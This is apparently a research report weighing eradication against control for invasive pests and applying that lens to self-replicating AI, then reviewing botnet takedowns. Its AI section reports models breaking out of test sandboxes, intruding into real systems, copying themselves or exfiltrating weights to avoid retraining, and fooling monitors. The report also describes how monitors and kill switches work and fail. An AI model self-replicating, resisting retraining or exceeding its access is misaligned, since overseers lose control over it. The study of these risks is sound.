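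The same reasoning applies to choosing between eradication and control. If control costs £100,000 a year, paying for it forever at a 5% discount rate is equivalent to paying £2 million now. An eradication attempt with an 88% chance of success is worth up to £1.76 million, assuming that failure means going back to control. At a 10% discount rate, that maximum halves. These figures hold only if control prevents as much damage as eradication would, which is often not the case on islands, where even a few rats or goats might wipe out a species that lives nowhere else.

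Control is usually a better choice than eradication if new animals will keep arriving. Baiting to remove foxes from Yathong Nature Reserve in Australia initially cost $18,000, and baiting the surrounding land to keep others out cost another $16,000 a year. That yearly cost would continue even if no foxes lived in the reserve. Control also makes sense where some animals are out of reach, or where people value the pest. Australia exported feral pig meat when Bomford and O'Brien were writing, and eradicating the pigs would have ended that trade.

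Control can work well if reducing numbers prevents most of the damage, or if only a small area needs protection. *Rattus population genomics across the Haida Gwaii archipelago* argues for eradicating rats from natural areas, but accepts that permanent traps and barriers can protect crops. In Egmont National Park, the number of goats killed per hunter per day stayed low from 1987 to 1999. This suggests that hunting kept the population down, though the low kill rate could be partly due to goats becoming warier.

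Parkes warned managers that a team trying to eradicate a pest has failed even if it kills 99% of the animals. A failed attempt may still reduce the damage the pest does. Mice survived the attempt on Gough, but Samaniego reports that the birds had a good breeding season afterwards. The benefit will fade as the mice recover, and one good season is poor value for more than £9 million. A cheaper method that achieved the same reduction every year could protect many of the chicks.

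## AI systems that copy themselves and plans to shut them down

In tests, AI models have broken into other computers, copied themselves there and started the copies running. To survive without its operator, an AI system would have to do this against real defences, pay for or steal the computers it uses, and stop people from switching it off.

### What a copy needs to keep running

A copy of a model needs the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, to run. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but a closed model such as Claude would have to steal its weights from the company that runs it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters that took up about 119 gigabytes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026)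 reports that some of the most advanced models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At the same size per parameter, 5 trillion parameters would take up nearly 5,000 gigabytes, and the developer would have a good chance of noticing a transfer that large.

Computing power is probably the tightest limit. Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and Air and colleagues say that few servers reachable from the internet have suitable ones. Their largest model needed two high-end GPUs, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, while two smaller models each ran on a single GPU for $1 to $2 an hour. Without computing power, a copy is only a file and does no harm, but it can start working again as soon as a person or program runs it.

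If a system rents its computers at $1 to $2 an hour, each copy would have to earn roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year to cover the rent. Stolen machines are free to use, but their owners may notice the extra load and wipe them. A copy also needs a harness, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of a task, but harnesses are often free to download.

### Copying in test settings

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, measure how well a model can obtain resources, extract weights, install itself on new machines and stay there. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of its components.

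The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families with ten attempts at each task. This measure is generous because a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. RepliBench also scores the components separately, so it can't show whether a model could complete them all in sequence.

Pan and colleagues (2025) set an easier task. They gave an open-weight model direct access to the target computer, and it copied itself there in 70% of attempts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an evidence review, compares this study with RepliBench and calls the evidence on replication speculative and conflicting. The results conflict less than this suggests, because a model can be good at installing itself on a machine it already controls and still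 be unable to find, pay for and keep such machines. The review adds that neither study shows sustained replication past a realistic series of obstacles.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a web server, copy a model onto it and get that model to answer requests. The percentages below exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

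| Model | Weights | Runs | Took over the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 36 | 97% | 81% |

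Only the Qwen results show self-replication in the strict sense. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of the largest Qwen model instead. Even the oldest Claude model tested took over the server every time, so nearly all of the improvement across Claude models was in getting the copy to work. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting these refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. Excluding refusals is reasonable when judging what a criminal could do, because further training can remove a model's tendency to refuse.

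In a separate run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment. The run shows that a copy can make further copies, but not how reliably it can do so. When the researchers tested the largest Qwen model one stage at a time, it succeeded 19% of the time at the first stage, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

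If each copy had only one attempt, a population with these success rates would die out, like an infection that passes to fewer than one new animal per case. A copy that can keep trying needs about three attempts on average to succeed at a success rate of 33%, and around 16 at 6%. Whether the population grows depends on how many suitable servers each copy can find before someone removes it. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers told the agent which server to attack.

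The servers were also easy targets. Each had one deliberate flaw and none of the usual defences, and each stored login details that real websites rarely expose. O'Reilly, a critic quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, said that malicious software has copied itself for decades, but knew of no case outside a test where it had carried its own language model. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI acting on its own. Air and colleagues accept that finding vulnerable servers with GPUs is probably the main obstacle.

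A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, could get around the shortage of GPUs by sharing them. The security research group cleverhans describes an AI worm in which infected machines with little computing power send their questions to infected machines that have GPUs. This lets the worm infect a much wider range of machines, but defenders who found the ones with GPUs could leave many of the others unable to do anything new. In one worm test described by the newsletter Import AI (2026), about 37% of full attacks succeeded.

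The newest tests use much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report Anthropic's experiments with household devices. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and the model ran slowly. In a separate experiment, they released an AI worm on a simulated network of eight such devices. The worm reached all eight in four of five trials with GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimate from past rates of improvement that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

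Nolan quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Critics also complained that the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). These objections are largely right about what the experiments demonstrated. A small model ran on cheap devices, and a large one spread across simulated ones, but no model did both. The forecast for small models is a separate claim that depends on whether they keep improving at the same rate.

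In these experiments, when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model on a device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes helped with installation, but the experiments did not test whether surviving copies could pass on ways to avoid removal.

None of these experiments involved removing some copies while others spread. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer, in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the services an agent has deployed to see whether the threat of termination prompts the agent to replicate. To show that partial suppression backfires, researchers would also have to compare the number of copies with and without the shutdowns.

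### Intrusions into real systems

AI models have accidentally broken into real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in July, and the company's September assessment added a fourth. In all four, the instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

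These incidents show that a model can break into real organisations, but they are not evidence of self-copying. Only the package spread to other machines, and Anthropic's summary of the four cases mentions no attempt by Claude to move its weights or start another copy of itself. In each run, one instance worked alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign that any instance tried to hide what it was doing. Ending the run would have stopped the model, but not the package it had published.

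Mythos 5 tried to obtain resources. It was trying to get an email account, but signing up required a phone number, so it searched for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it switched to a free email service. This is weak evidence about whether a model could support itself, because it would have to pay for a GPU every hour, and the email account was free.

Intrusions can also go unnoticed for months. The fourth case dates from January 2026, and Anthropic identified it only in August, although it had the full transcript. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, but the scan did not cover open-weight models on other people's machines, where investigators may have no transcripts to search.

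Other incidents fit the pattern only partly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that these agents worked together to compromise Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Cooperating agents resemble a distributed system more closely than a lone Claude does, but they can cooperate without copying themselves.

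### From capability to a lasting population

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the best-known early analysis of how self-copying AI might become a lasting problem. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR's researchers thought rogue agents could earn substantial sums from existing kinds of scam and obtain GPUs through illegitimate channels, and that authorities probably couldn't shut down groups of agents that hid well. These were assumptions about what future agents could do, made before the Palisade and Anthropic experiments.

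METR nevertheless gave low priority to a separate testing threshold for this threat and chose to measure general autonomy instead. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic removed replication from its list of capabilities that require stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer treats it as a reason to delay a release.

Zhou and Freeman's scenario replaces data centres with cheap household devices. They expect the number of infected devices to double every few days, but this has to be an estimate because no small model has yet completed the process. If the number doubled every three days and nobody intervened, one infected device would become about 1,000 in a month. To stop the growth, people would have to clean up about 21% of the infected devices every day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, during which the number would grow tenfold. Households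 with an infected TV box might take much longer to notice.

In all of these scenarios, something has to start the copying. A person could release an AI worm on purpose, or an agent could begin copying itself on its own initiative, though the evidence for the second is weaker. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as its measure of the ability to self-copy rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

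But models have tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them a reason to. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves when under pressure to keep a service running. Deliberate release therefore seems a nearer risk than models copying themselves on their own initiative, but both are risks.

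Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. A highly capable system that has only just escaped still depends on computers that people can identify, so they could stop it if they acted quickly. A "swarm" of less capable agents might be spread over cloud servers and household devices, and would be hard to eradicate because there would be so many agents in so many places. Of these scenarios, the swarm is the most like a pest population.

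### Vermeer's three options

Vermeer's paper for RAND considers a much worse case, in which a rogue AI has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. It examines only options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so Vermeer's doubts about the global options don't apply to them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials deciding how to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

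One of Vermeer's options is a "hunter/killer" AI that would spread from machine to machine and delete any copies of the rogue AI it found. It wouldn't need a list of the copies beforehand, but it would have to get into every machine that held one, including machines the rogue AI had secured. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen computing power. Restrictions strong enough to keep the hunter under control might also make it too weak to win. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options but calls them highly speculative.

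Shutting down the internet could contain the AI without anyone having to find the copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Stopping the routing of traffic** would require control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States.
- **Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses** looks more feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. But stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
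- **Disconnecting cables and exchange points** would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchanges and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and some key cables could disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain.

People would then have to coordinate the search for surviving copies without the internet.

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons in or near space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. A pulse would affect every machine in an area, including those not known to hold a copy of the AI. But each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

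Even then, some copies could survive. A windowless building with metal walls can weaken the pulse tenfold, and large computing centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The attack could also harm people more than the AI by destroying power supplies and communications, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to all be met at once.

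### Containment before elimination

Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which stops the AI from spreading and acting freely, and threat neutralisation, which removes the remaining threat. Containment cuts off what the AI depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. It doesn't have to destroy every copy, because a contained copy can do little harm. People must eliminate the threat before they lift the restrictions, or the surviving copies can spread and act freely again, much as they did before containment.

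The severity of the measures rises with the danger:

| Class | Typical measures | What they assume about the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems, up to one data centre | People know where the copies are |
| 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks; closing groups of data centres | The copies depend on infrastructure that authorities can control |
| 2 | Emergency shutdown of power and production | The copies can't keep going without public infrastructure |

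Gruetzemacher warns that the assumption behind Class 1 could fail if an AI had spread to household devices. Class 2 could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care and supplies of food and water, so the framework reserves it for the most extreme emergencies.

Dormant copies are a problem for any of these measures. An AI could store its weights across many devices and arrange to restart when people began lifting the restrictions. Keeping some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely would prevent this, but Gruetzemacher thinks few societies would do so. Replacing the affected computers and networks would make it almost certain that the threat was gone, but would be enormously expensive.

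Under the framework, authorities should maintain each measure until they have verified that the threat is gone, but the framework doesn't cover methods of detection and verification. This is a serious gap because, as with rats on an island, finding no active copies doesn't show that none remain, and a dormant copy leaves even fewer signs to detect than a wary rat. The framework is therefore more useful for deciding what to do first than when it is safe to stop.

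Vermeer and Gruetzemacher also differ on the order. Vermeer suggests that AI tools could attack the rogue AI first, and internet shutdowns could then limit any further spread. Gruetzemacher would contain it first and use a hunting AI later, because hunting takes time and doesn't immediately cut off the resources the rogue AI needs. Similarly, the Czech Republic and Belgium put up fences before culling wild boar. But a complete network shutdown would stop a hunting AI from reaching infected machines, so containing the rogue AI first works best if authorities can divide the network into sections and search each one separately.

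### Shutdown systems at AI companies

Most of the systems that companies described in 2026 are meant to stop an agent before it escapes. According to Axios, OpenAI uses an AI monitor to read its agents' written reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. The company aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. The system depends on the agent still running where OpenAI can read its reasoning and stop it.

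Anthropic's monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour and delay risky actions. Axios reports a test in which 40 simulated attacks were each run ten times. The monitoring caught the same eight attacks in all ten runs and missed the same 20 in all ten, so repeating the check did not help catch those 20. Repeated surveys with one kind of trap can likewise keep missing the same wary animals.

Anthropic tested other monitors on the transcripts of its real incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true.

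MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, an agent or a whole company account. It blocks the login credentials an agent needs to do its work. This could stop many copies at once without anyone locating them, if they all rely on credentials the operator controls. A copy running its own weights on a stolen computer might not need those credentials.

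Controls built into the chips could reach more copies. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. Authorities could then disable a copy by refusing to license the chip it ran on, even if the machine's owner didn't know the copy was there. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need better protection against tampering, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build it into all such chips. Licensing only the most advanced chips wouldn't affect copies on older GPUs or cheap TV boxes.

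## What happened when botnets and other online systems were partly taken down

A botnet is a network of computers that one operator has infected with malicious software and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. The operator uses it to send spam, steal passwords or attack websites, or rents it to other criminals. Police and technology companies have tried to shut botnets down since at least 2008, but have rarely reached every part of one.

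Takedowns of botnets and other online systems are the closest existing evidence on partly suppressing a distributed AI system. A botnet runs on many machines in different places, spreads to new ones, and can recover from losing some of them. A takedown is a coordinated seizure of the machines, accounts or addresses on which a system depends. Most takedowns target the control servers that send orders to the infected computers, and the computers usually stay infected.

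The main difference is that people do the adapting. When a botnet loses a server, its operator rents another, and when a site that sells attacks disappears, its customers look for another. These cases are therefore better evidence about open-weight models, which people also spread, than about AI agents that would have to recover without human help.

### Spam after 12 botnet shutdowns

Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues made the widest comparison in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (2015). They used ten years of data from a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody has published or used, so that everything sent there is spam. For 260 internet providers in 60 countries, they estimated the share of customers whose machines were sending spam. Their model predicted each week's share mainly from the previous week's, and they measured how far the actual share departed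 from the prediction after 12 shutdowns, one of which (Spamit.com) was voluntary.

| Target | Date | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bredolab | Oct 2010 | Servers seized, arrest | −12% | −17% |
| Rustock | Mar 2011 | Servers seized | −20% | −14% |
| Waledac | Mar 2010 | Communications cut | No clear change | −4% |
| Spamit.com | Oct 2010 | Closed voluntarily | No clear change | +6% |
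| Hermes-Carberp | Jun 2012 | Arrests | +21% | +9% |
| Coreflood | Apr 2011 | Communications cut | −7% | +14% |
| Kelihos variant | Apr 2012 | Communications cut | No clear change | +30% |
| Kelihos | Sep 2011 | Communications cut | +6% | +32% |
| Mariposa | Dec 2009 | Control servers taken over | +36% | +35% |
| McColo | Nov 2008 | Communications cut | −17% | +45% |
| Grum | Jul 2012 | Communications cut | −11% | +49% |
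| Virut | Jan 2013 | Communications cut | −22% | +114% |

Spam fell in the first week after six of the shutdowns. After six weeks, it was above the predicted level in nine cases and below it in three, which would make backfire the usual result.

That conclusion is too strong, because the method attributes every change in worldwide spam during those weeks to the takedown, including changes caused by unrelated gangs' new campaigns. Spam is volatile enough for this to matter. At one Pakistani provider, the share of infected customers rose more than 800-fold in a single week. Some shutdowns came so close together that the model couldn't separate their effects. The trap also recorded a continuing decline in spam through 2013 and 2014, so the large increases after Grum and Virut can't have lasted long. Running the same calculation for weeks without a takedown would show how often spam changes this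 much anyway.

The increase in spam after the Mariposa takedown has a plausible direct cause. The attackers regained control of the botnet and used it to attack internet providers.

The effects also varied by place. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, the infected share had fallen in South America and risen elsewhere. After the Bredolab takedown, one of the three successes, the infected share nearly doubled in the Czech Republic. Edwards and colleagues suggest that operators who lose machines in one region may look for vulnerable ones in another, but the spam counts can't show whether the same operators were responsible.

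### Police action against attack services

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Many websites sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, often to gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. The sellers bounce much of their traffic off badly configured machines, so researchers can run decoys that look like these machines and count the attacks in which sellers try to use them.

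*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used these counts to measure the effect of police actions between 2016 and 2019, adjusting for season and underlying trend. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two later waves of seizures using two sets of decoys, a security company's records and the sellers' published totals. The first three rows below come from the 2019 study and the last two from the 2025 study.

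| Action | Change in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its section for attack services, Oct 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest service, Apr 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, with three arrests, Dec 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 49 domains, with arrests, Dec 2022 | −13% to −43% | About 6 weeks | 0.8–2.6 |
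| US authorities seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No significant change | – | – |

The last column multiplies the size of the fall by its duration. A 32% fall for ten weeks, for example, avoids as many attacks as normally happen in 3.2 weeks. By this measure the first four actions all helped, although none had a lasting effect on the number of attacks.

After Dutch police led the takedown of Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% (95% confidence interval 94 to 211%) for four weeks, although attacks fell worldwide. Collier and colleagues think the attackers were taking revenge.

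The researchers' method was better at finding falls in attacks than rises. They looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the expected level and then matched those periods to police actions, so their list would not have included a worldwide increase after a takedown. The decoys also miss attacks that don't bounce off other machines. From March 2019, the sellers' own totals grew while the decoys recorded little growth, probably because sellers were switching to botnets that attack directly.

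The seizures of December 2022 hit 48 services, about half of those operating at the time. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours. The returning sites attracted 80 to 90% fewer visits than the originals, but the number of attacks recovered in about six weeks. New, smaller services seem to have filled much of the gap. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that sellers reported, survived both waves. The seizures may have had less effect than the table suggests, because the number of attacks often drops around Christmas anyway.

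In May 2023 the authorities took down 11 services, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back. The operators most willing to quit had probably left in December, and this sorting could explain why every service returned without any operator having become more determined. The four sources of data differ in how precisely they measure the effect of this second wave. The security company's records and the sellers' totals are compatible with anything from about 10% fewer attacks to about 17% more. Data from one set of decoys are compatible with anything from 27% fewer attacks to more than twice as many.

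The same decoys recorded more attacks after the market recovered from the first wave of seizures than before the seizures. The market might have grown anyway, so the seizures may not have caused the increase. In Collier and colleagues' model, attacks grew by about 1% a week between 2016 and 2019. At that rate, a market that returned to its trend after ten weeks would be about 10% above its old level.

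A small lasting increase could still matter, and data this noisy might not show it. If attacks fell by 32% for ten weeks and then ran 8% above trend for the rest of the year, the increase would cancel out the earlier drop.

### Emotet, Lumma and StealC

Emotet was a botnet that delivered other criminals' malicious software. Police in several countries took over its servers in January 2021. It returned that November, after another botnet, TrickBot, began installing it on machines TrickBot had already infected. Removing every copy of Emotet would not have prevented its return, because its operators could still start again on someone else's network. Still, the ten-month gap was much longer than most interruptions to attack services.

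Lumma, a program that steals passwords, recovered far sooner. In May 2025 police and companies seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domains. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the number of customer accounts Lumma targeted dipped only slightly that month and returned to usual levels in June and July. The security company counted only attacks on its own customers, so the pattern may have differed for other victims.

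Lumma's developer said that the main server was in a country where the police couldn't confiscate it. According to the developer, the police broke in remotely and wiped its disks twice, including the backups, but the team regained access and disabled the feature that had let them in.

Later in 2025, someone exposed Lumma's alleged core members. Trend Micro reports that Lumma's activity then declined markedly and that many customers moved to two rivals, Vidar and StealC. The exposure seems to have hurt Lumma more than losing 2,300 domains, perhaps because customers no longer trusted the people running it. Activity picked up again from the week of 20 October.

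Police then targeted StealC itself, along with two other malware networks, in a June operation that was part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign that began in 2024 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). In November they dismantled another 102 StealC servers (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). StealC's operators may have rebuilt after June, or the first operation may have missed these servers. It is too early to tell whether the November operation worked.

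A takedown can succeed without cleaning the infected machines. Investigators "sinkholed" Conficker, a botnet of millions of computers, by redirecting the machines' requests for instructions to a server the investigators controlled. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used data from that server to study the clean-up over six years. Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines were still infected years after the sinkholing. The clean-up largely failed as measured by the number of infections, but an infected machine does much less harm when the botnet's operators can't reach it.

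### Where the users and files went

When authorities seized AlphaBay, an illegal market on the dark web (sites reachable only through anonymising software), many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa. They didn't know that Dutch police were monitoring Hansa's server. The move preserved some of the trade for a while, but it also gave the police information about these users.

Displacement is often incomplete. Collier and colleagues cite a study of Operation Onymous, a police crackdown on several dark-web drug markets. The number of active dealers fell for about two months, and drug purchases fell by less, but the crackdown had no long-term effect. When a hacking forum closed its section for attack services, a replacement attracted almost 800 members and then closed in 2018. When PayPal cut off vDOS, an attack service, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin.

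People who know of an alternative can move more easily. After the December 2022 seizures, Vu and colleagues recorded visits to the seized sites from about 653,000 internet addresses. A quarter of them connected to more than one site, so at least some customers already knew several sellers.

The closest case to open-weight AI involves image models. In 2025 Civitai, a website where people share such models, removed those designed to produce pictures of real people. Users uploaded copies of many of them elsewhere, including to Hugging Face. After a takedown, an attack service has to buy a domain and win back its customers, but a copied model works exactly as before, and people can use it without contacting whoever made it. The ban could still have reduced the number of people using these models, because the new copies may take some effort to find. Checking this would require data on how many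 images people made with the models before and after the ban, not just the number of uploads.

### Which outcomes are common

The table sorts 21 cases by their main result, leaving out the voluntary closure of Spamit.com.

| Outcome | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fall that lasted as long as the study measured | Bredolab, Rustock, Waledac | 3 |
| Temporary fall, then recovery | Forum closure, Webstresser, Dec 2018 seizures, Dec 2022 seizures, Operation Onymous, Emotet, Lumma | 7 |
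| Temporary fall, then a rise above the predicted level | McColo, Coreflood, Grum, Virut | 4 |
| Rise above the predicted level with no initial fall | Mariposa, Kelihos, Kelihos variant, Hermes-Carberp | 4 |
| Relocation, with the total effect unknown | AlphaBay, Civitai | 2 |
| No clear change | May 2023 seizures | 1 |

The most common result was a temporary fall, which happened in 11 of the 21 cases. The study followed the three lasting falls for only six weeks, which is weak evidence that they lasted. Relocation was more common than the table shows, because Lumma's customers and some of the dark-web dealers also moved.

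All eight rises come from the spam study, whose method can't separate the effects of a takedown from those of other events. The increase in attacks on the Netherlands is stronger evidence of backfire, because it was large, it followed a takedown led by Dutch police, and the other countries studied had no similar increase. But it lasted a month and affected one country. So takedowns can backfire, but these cases don't show that they usually do.

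The selection of cases probably makes takedowns look less durable than they are, because security companies have more reason to write about a botnet that returns than about one that doesn't. On the other hand, police announcements tend to stress the number of servers seized, which doesn't show how much harm the operation prevented. LockBit, a group that locks victims' files for ransom, resurfaced a week after a major police operation, but that doesn't show whether it was as harmful as before.

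### What makes a takedown last

Seizing control servers has the best record in the spam study. Spam was lower six weeks after both takedowns that Edwards and colleagues class as seizures, but after only one of the seven that cut communications. Both seizures were thorough, and eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns* reports that Dutch police seized 143 Bredolab servers, while US marshals seized Rustock's servers from five hosting companies in seven cities and Microsoft blocked the addresses that controlled the botnet.

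Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the classification is debatable. Edwards and colleagues list Coreflood as a case of cut communications, but eWeek reports that the FBI seized its servers and replaced them with others that sent the malware a shutdown command. If Coreflood counts as a seizure, spam was lower after two of the three seizures. But Coreflood mainly stole banking details, so spam is a poor measure of whether that takedown worked.

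The effect of arrests is harder to isolate, because police usually make them alongside seizures. In the only spam case that involved arrests alone, spam rose. The forum closure involved no seizure and had the longest effect on attacks, but police had arrested the two alleged operators of vDOS seven weeks earlier. Arresting operators should at least stop them from restarting the next day. Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to have a lasting effect.

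Acting against many services at once seems to help, because customers then struggle to find one that works. Attacks fell for three weeks after police seized Webstresser alone, and for ten weeks after the seizures of December 2018. In December 2022 the FBI seized more than three times as many domains as in 2018, but attacks fell for only about six weeks. The number of domains may matter less than whether the largest sellers close. The 2018 seizures closed two of the three main sellers.

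Repeated takedowns are still largely untested. The second wave of seizures in 2023 had no measurable effect on attacks, although visits to the sites that returned fell almost to zero. Vu and colleagues suggest that more waves may be needed to drive out the most committed operators. The continuing campaign against StealC could provide a better test if someone publishes counts of infections or stolen passwords.

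Measures that reduce demand or criminals' income may work for longer than takedowns. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning people that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The number of attacks on the UK stopped growing, while attacks on the United States grew faster than before. Growth in the UK resumed a few months after the adverts ended. To explain the long decline in spam, Edwards and colleagues point to better filters and to Visa's stricter rules for merchants, which made it harder for spammers to collect payments. They think takedowns were not the main reason.

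### Whether takedowns lead to sturdier designs

*Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of three malware delivery operations that authorities tried to disrupt, warns that operators who remain free may rebuild their systems and make them more resilient. A takedown could then make the next one harder, even if it reduced harm for a while.

Lumma is the clearest example of operators changing their methods. Before the takedown, Lumma's operators hid most of their domains behind Cloudflare, a large American internet company. Within weeks, they were relying on it much less and using other hosts, including Russian ones that may be less responsive to police requests. They also moved away from public criminal forums. Given the timing, the takedown probably caused these changes, which made Lumma harder to find or seize but did not alter its basic design.

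The attack services provide weaker evidence. US companies had registered 88% of the domains seized in the first wave and 69% of those seized in the second. Operators may have been moving out of reach, but with only 13 domains in the second wave, chance could explain the difference. Operators also became quicker at getting a site running after registering a new domain, with the median time falling from eight hours to two. But the median time from seizure to return rose from 19 hours to 42.

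Some operators prepare for a seizure before it happens. Kopp and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, found a replacement domain that its operator registered in June 2018 and left unused until the FBI seized the original in December. Three days after the seizure, the replacement was among the million most visited sites. The operator had registered it two months after the Webstresser takedown, which may have been the reason, but this is a single case. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), an article about the same research, notes that the badly configured machines that made the attacks possible probably stayed online after the seizure of the websites that sold them.

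Takedowns can also make a market easier to disrupt by concentrating it. After the 2018 seizures, one surviving seller ended up with about 60% of the attacks. Collier and colleagues expected closing this seller to be especially disruptive. The later seizures did not concentrate the market this way.

The strongest claim would be that takedowns push operators towards networks with no central server, in which infected machines pass orders to one another. One such botnet, Sality, had about 15,000 machines and operated from 2003 until 2026, according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years with over 15,000 endpoints*. To disrupt it, the security company CrowdStrike added its own machines to the network and used them to erase the lists infected machines relied on to find one another.

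But Sality emerged five years before the earliest takedown in the spam study, so those takedowns can't explain why it had no central server. Sturdy botnets could also become more common because fragile ones are easier to remove, even if no operator changes a design. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare how botnets changed after takedowns with how botnets that weren't targeted changed over the same period. There is good evidence that operators change hosts and habits after a takedown, but little evidence that takedowns cause them to adopt fundamentally sturdier designs.

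## Whether the conditions for backfire hold for AI systems

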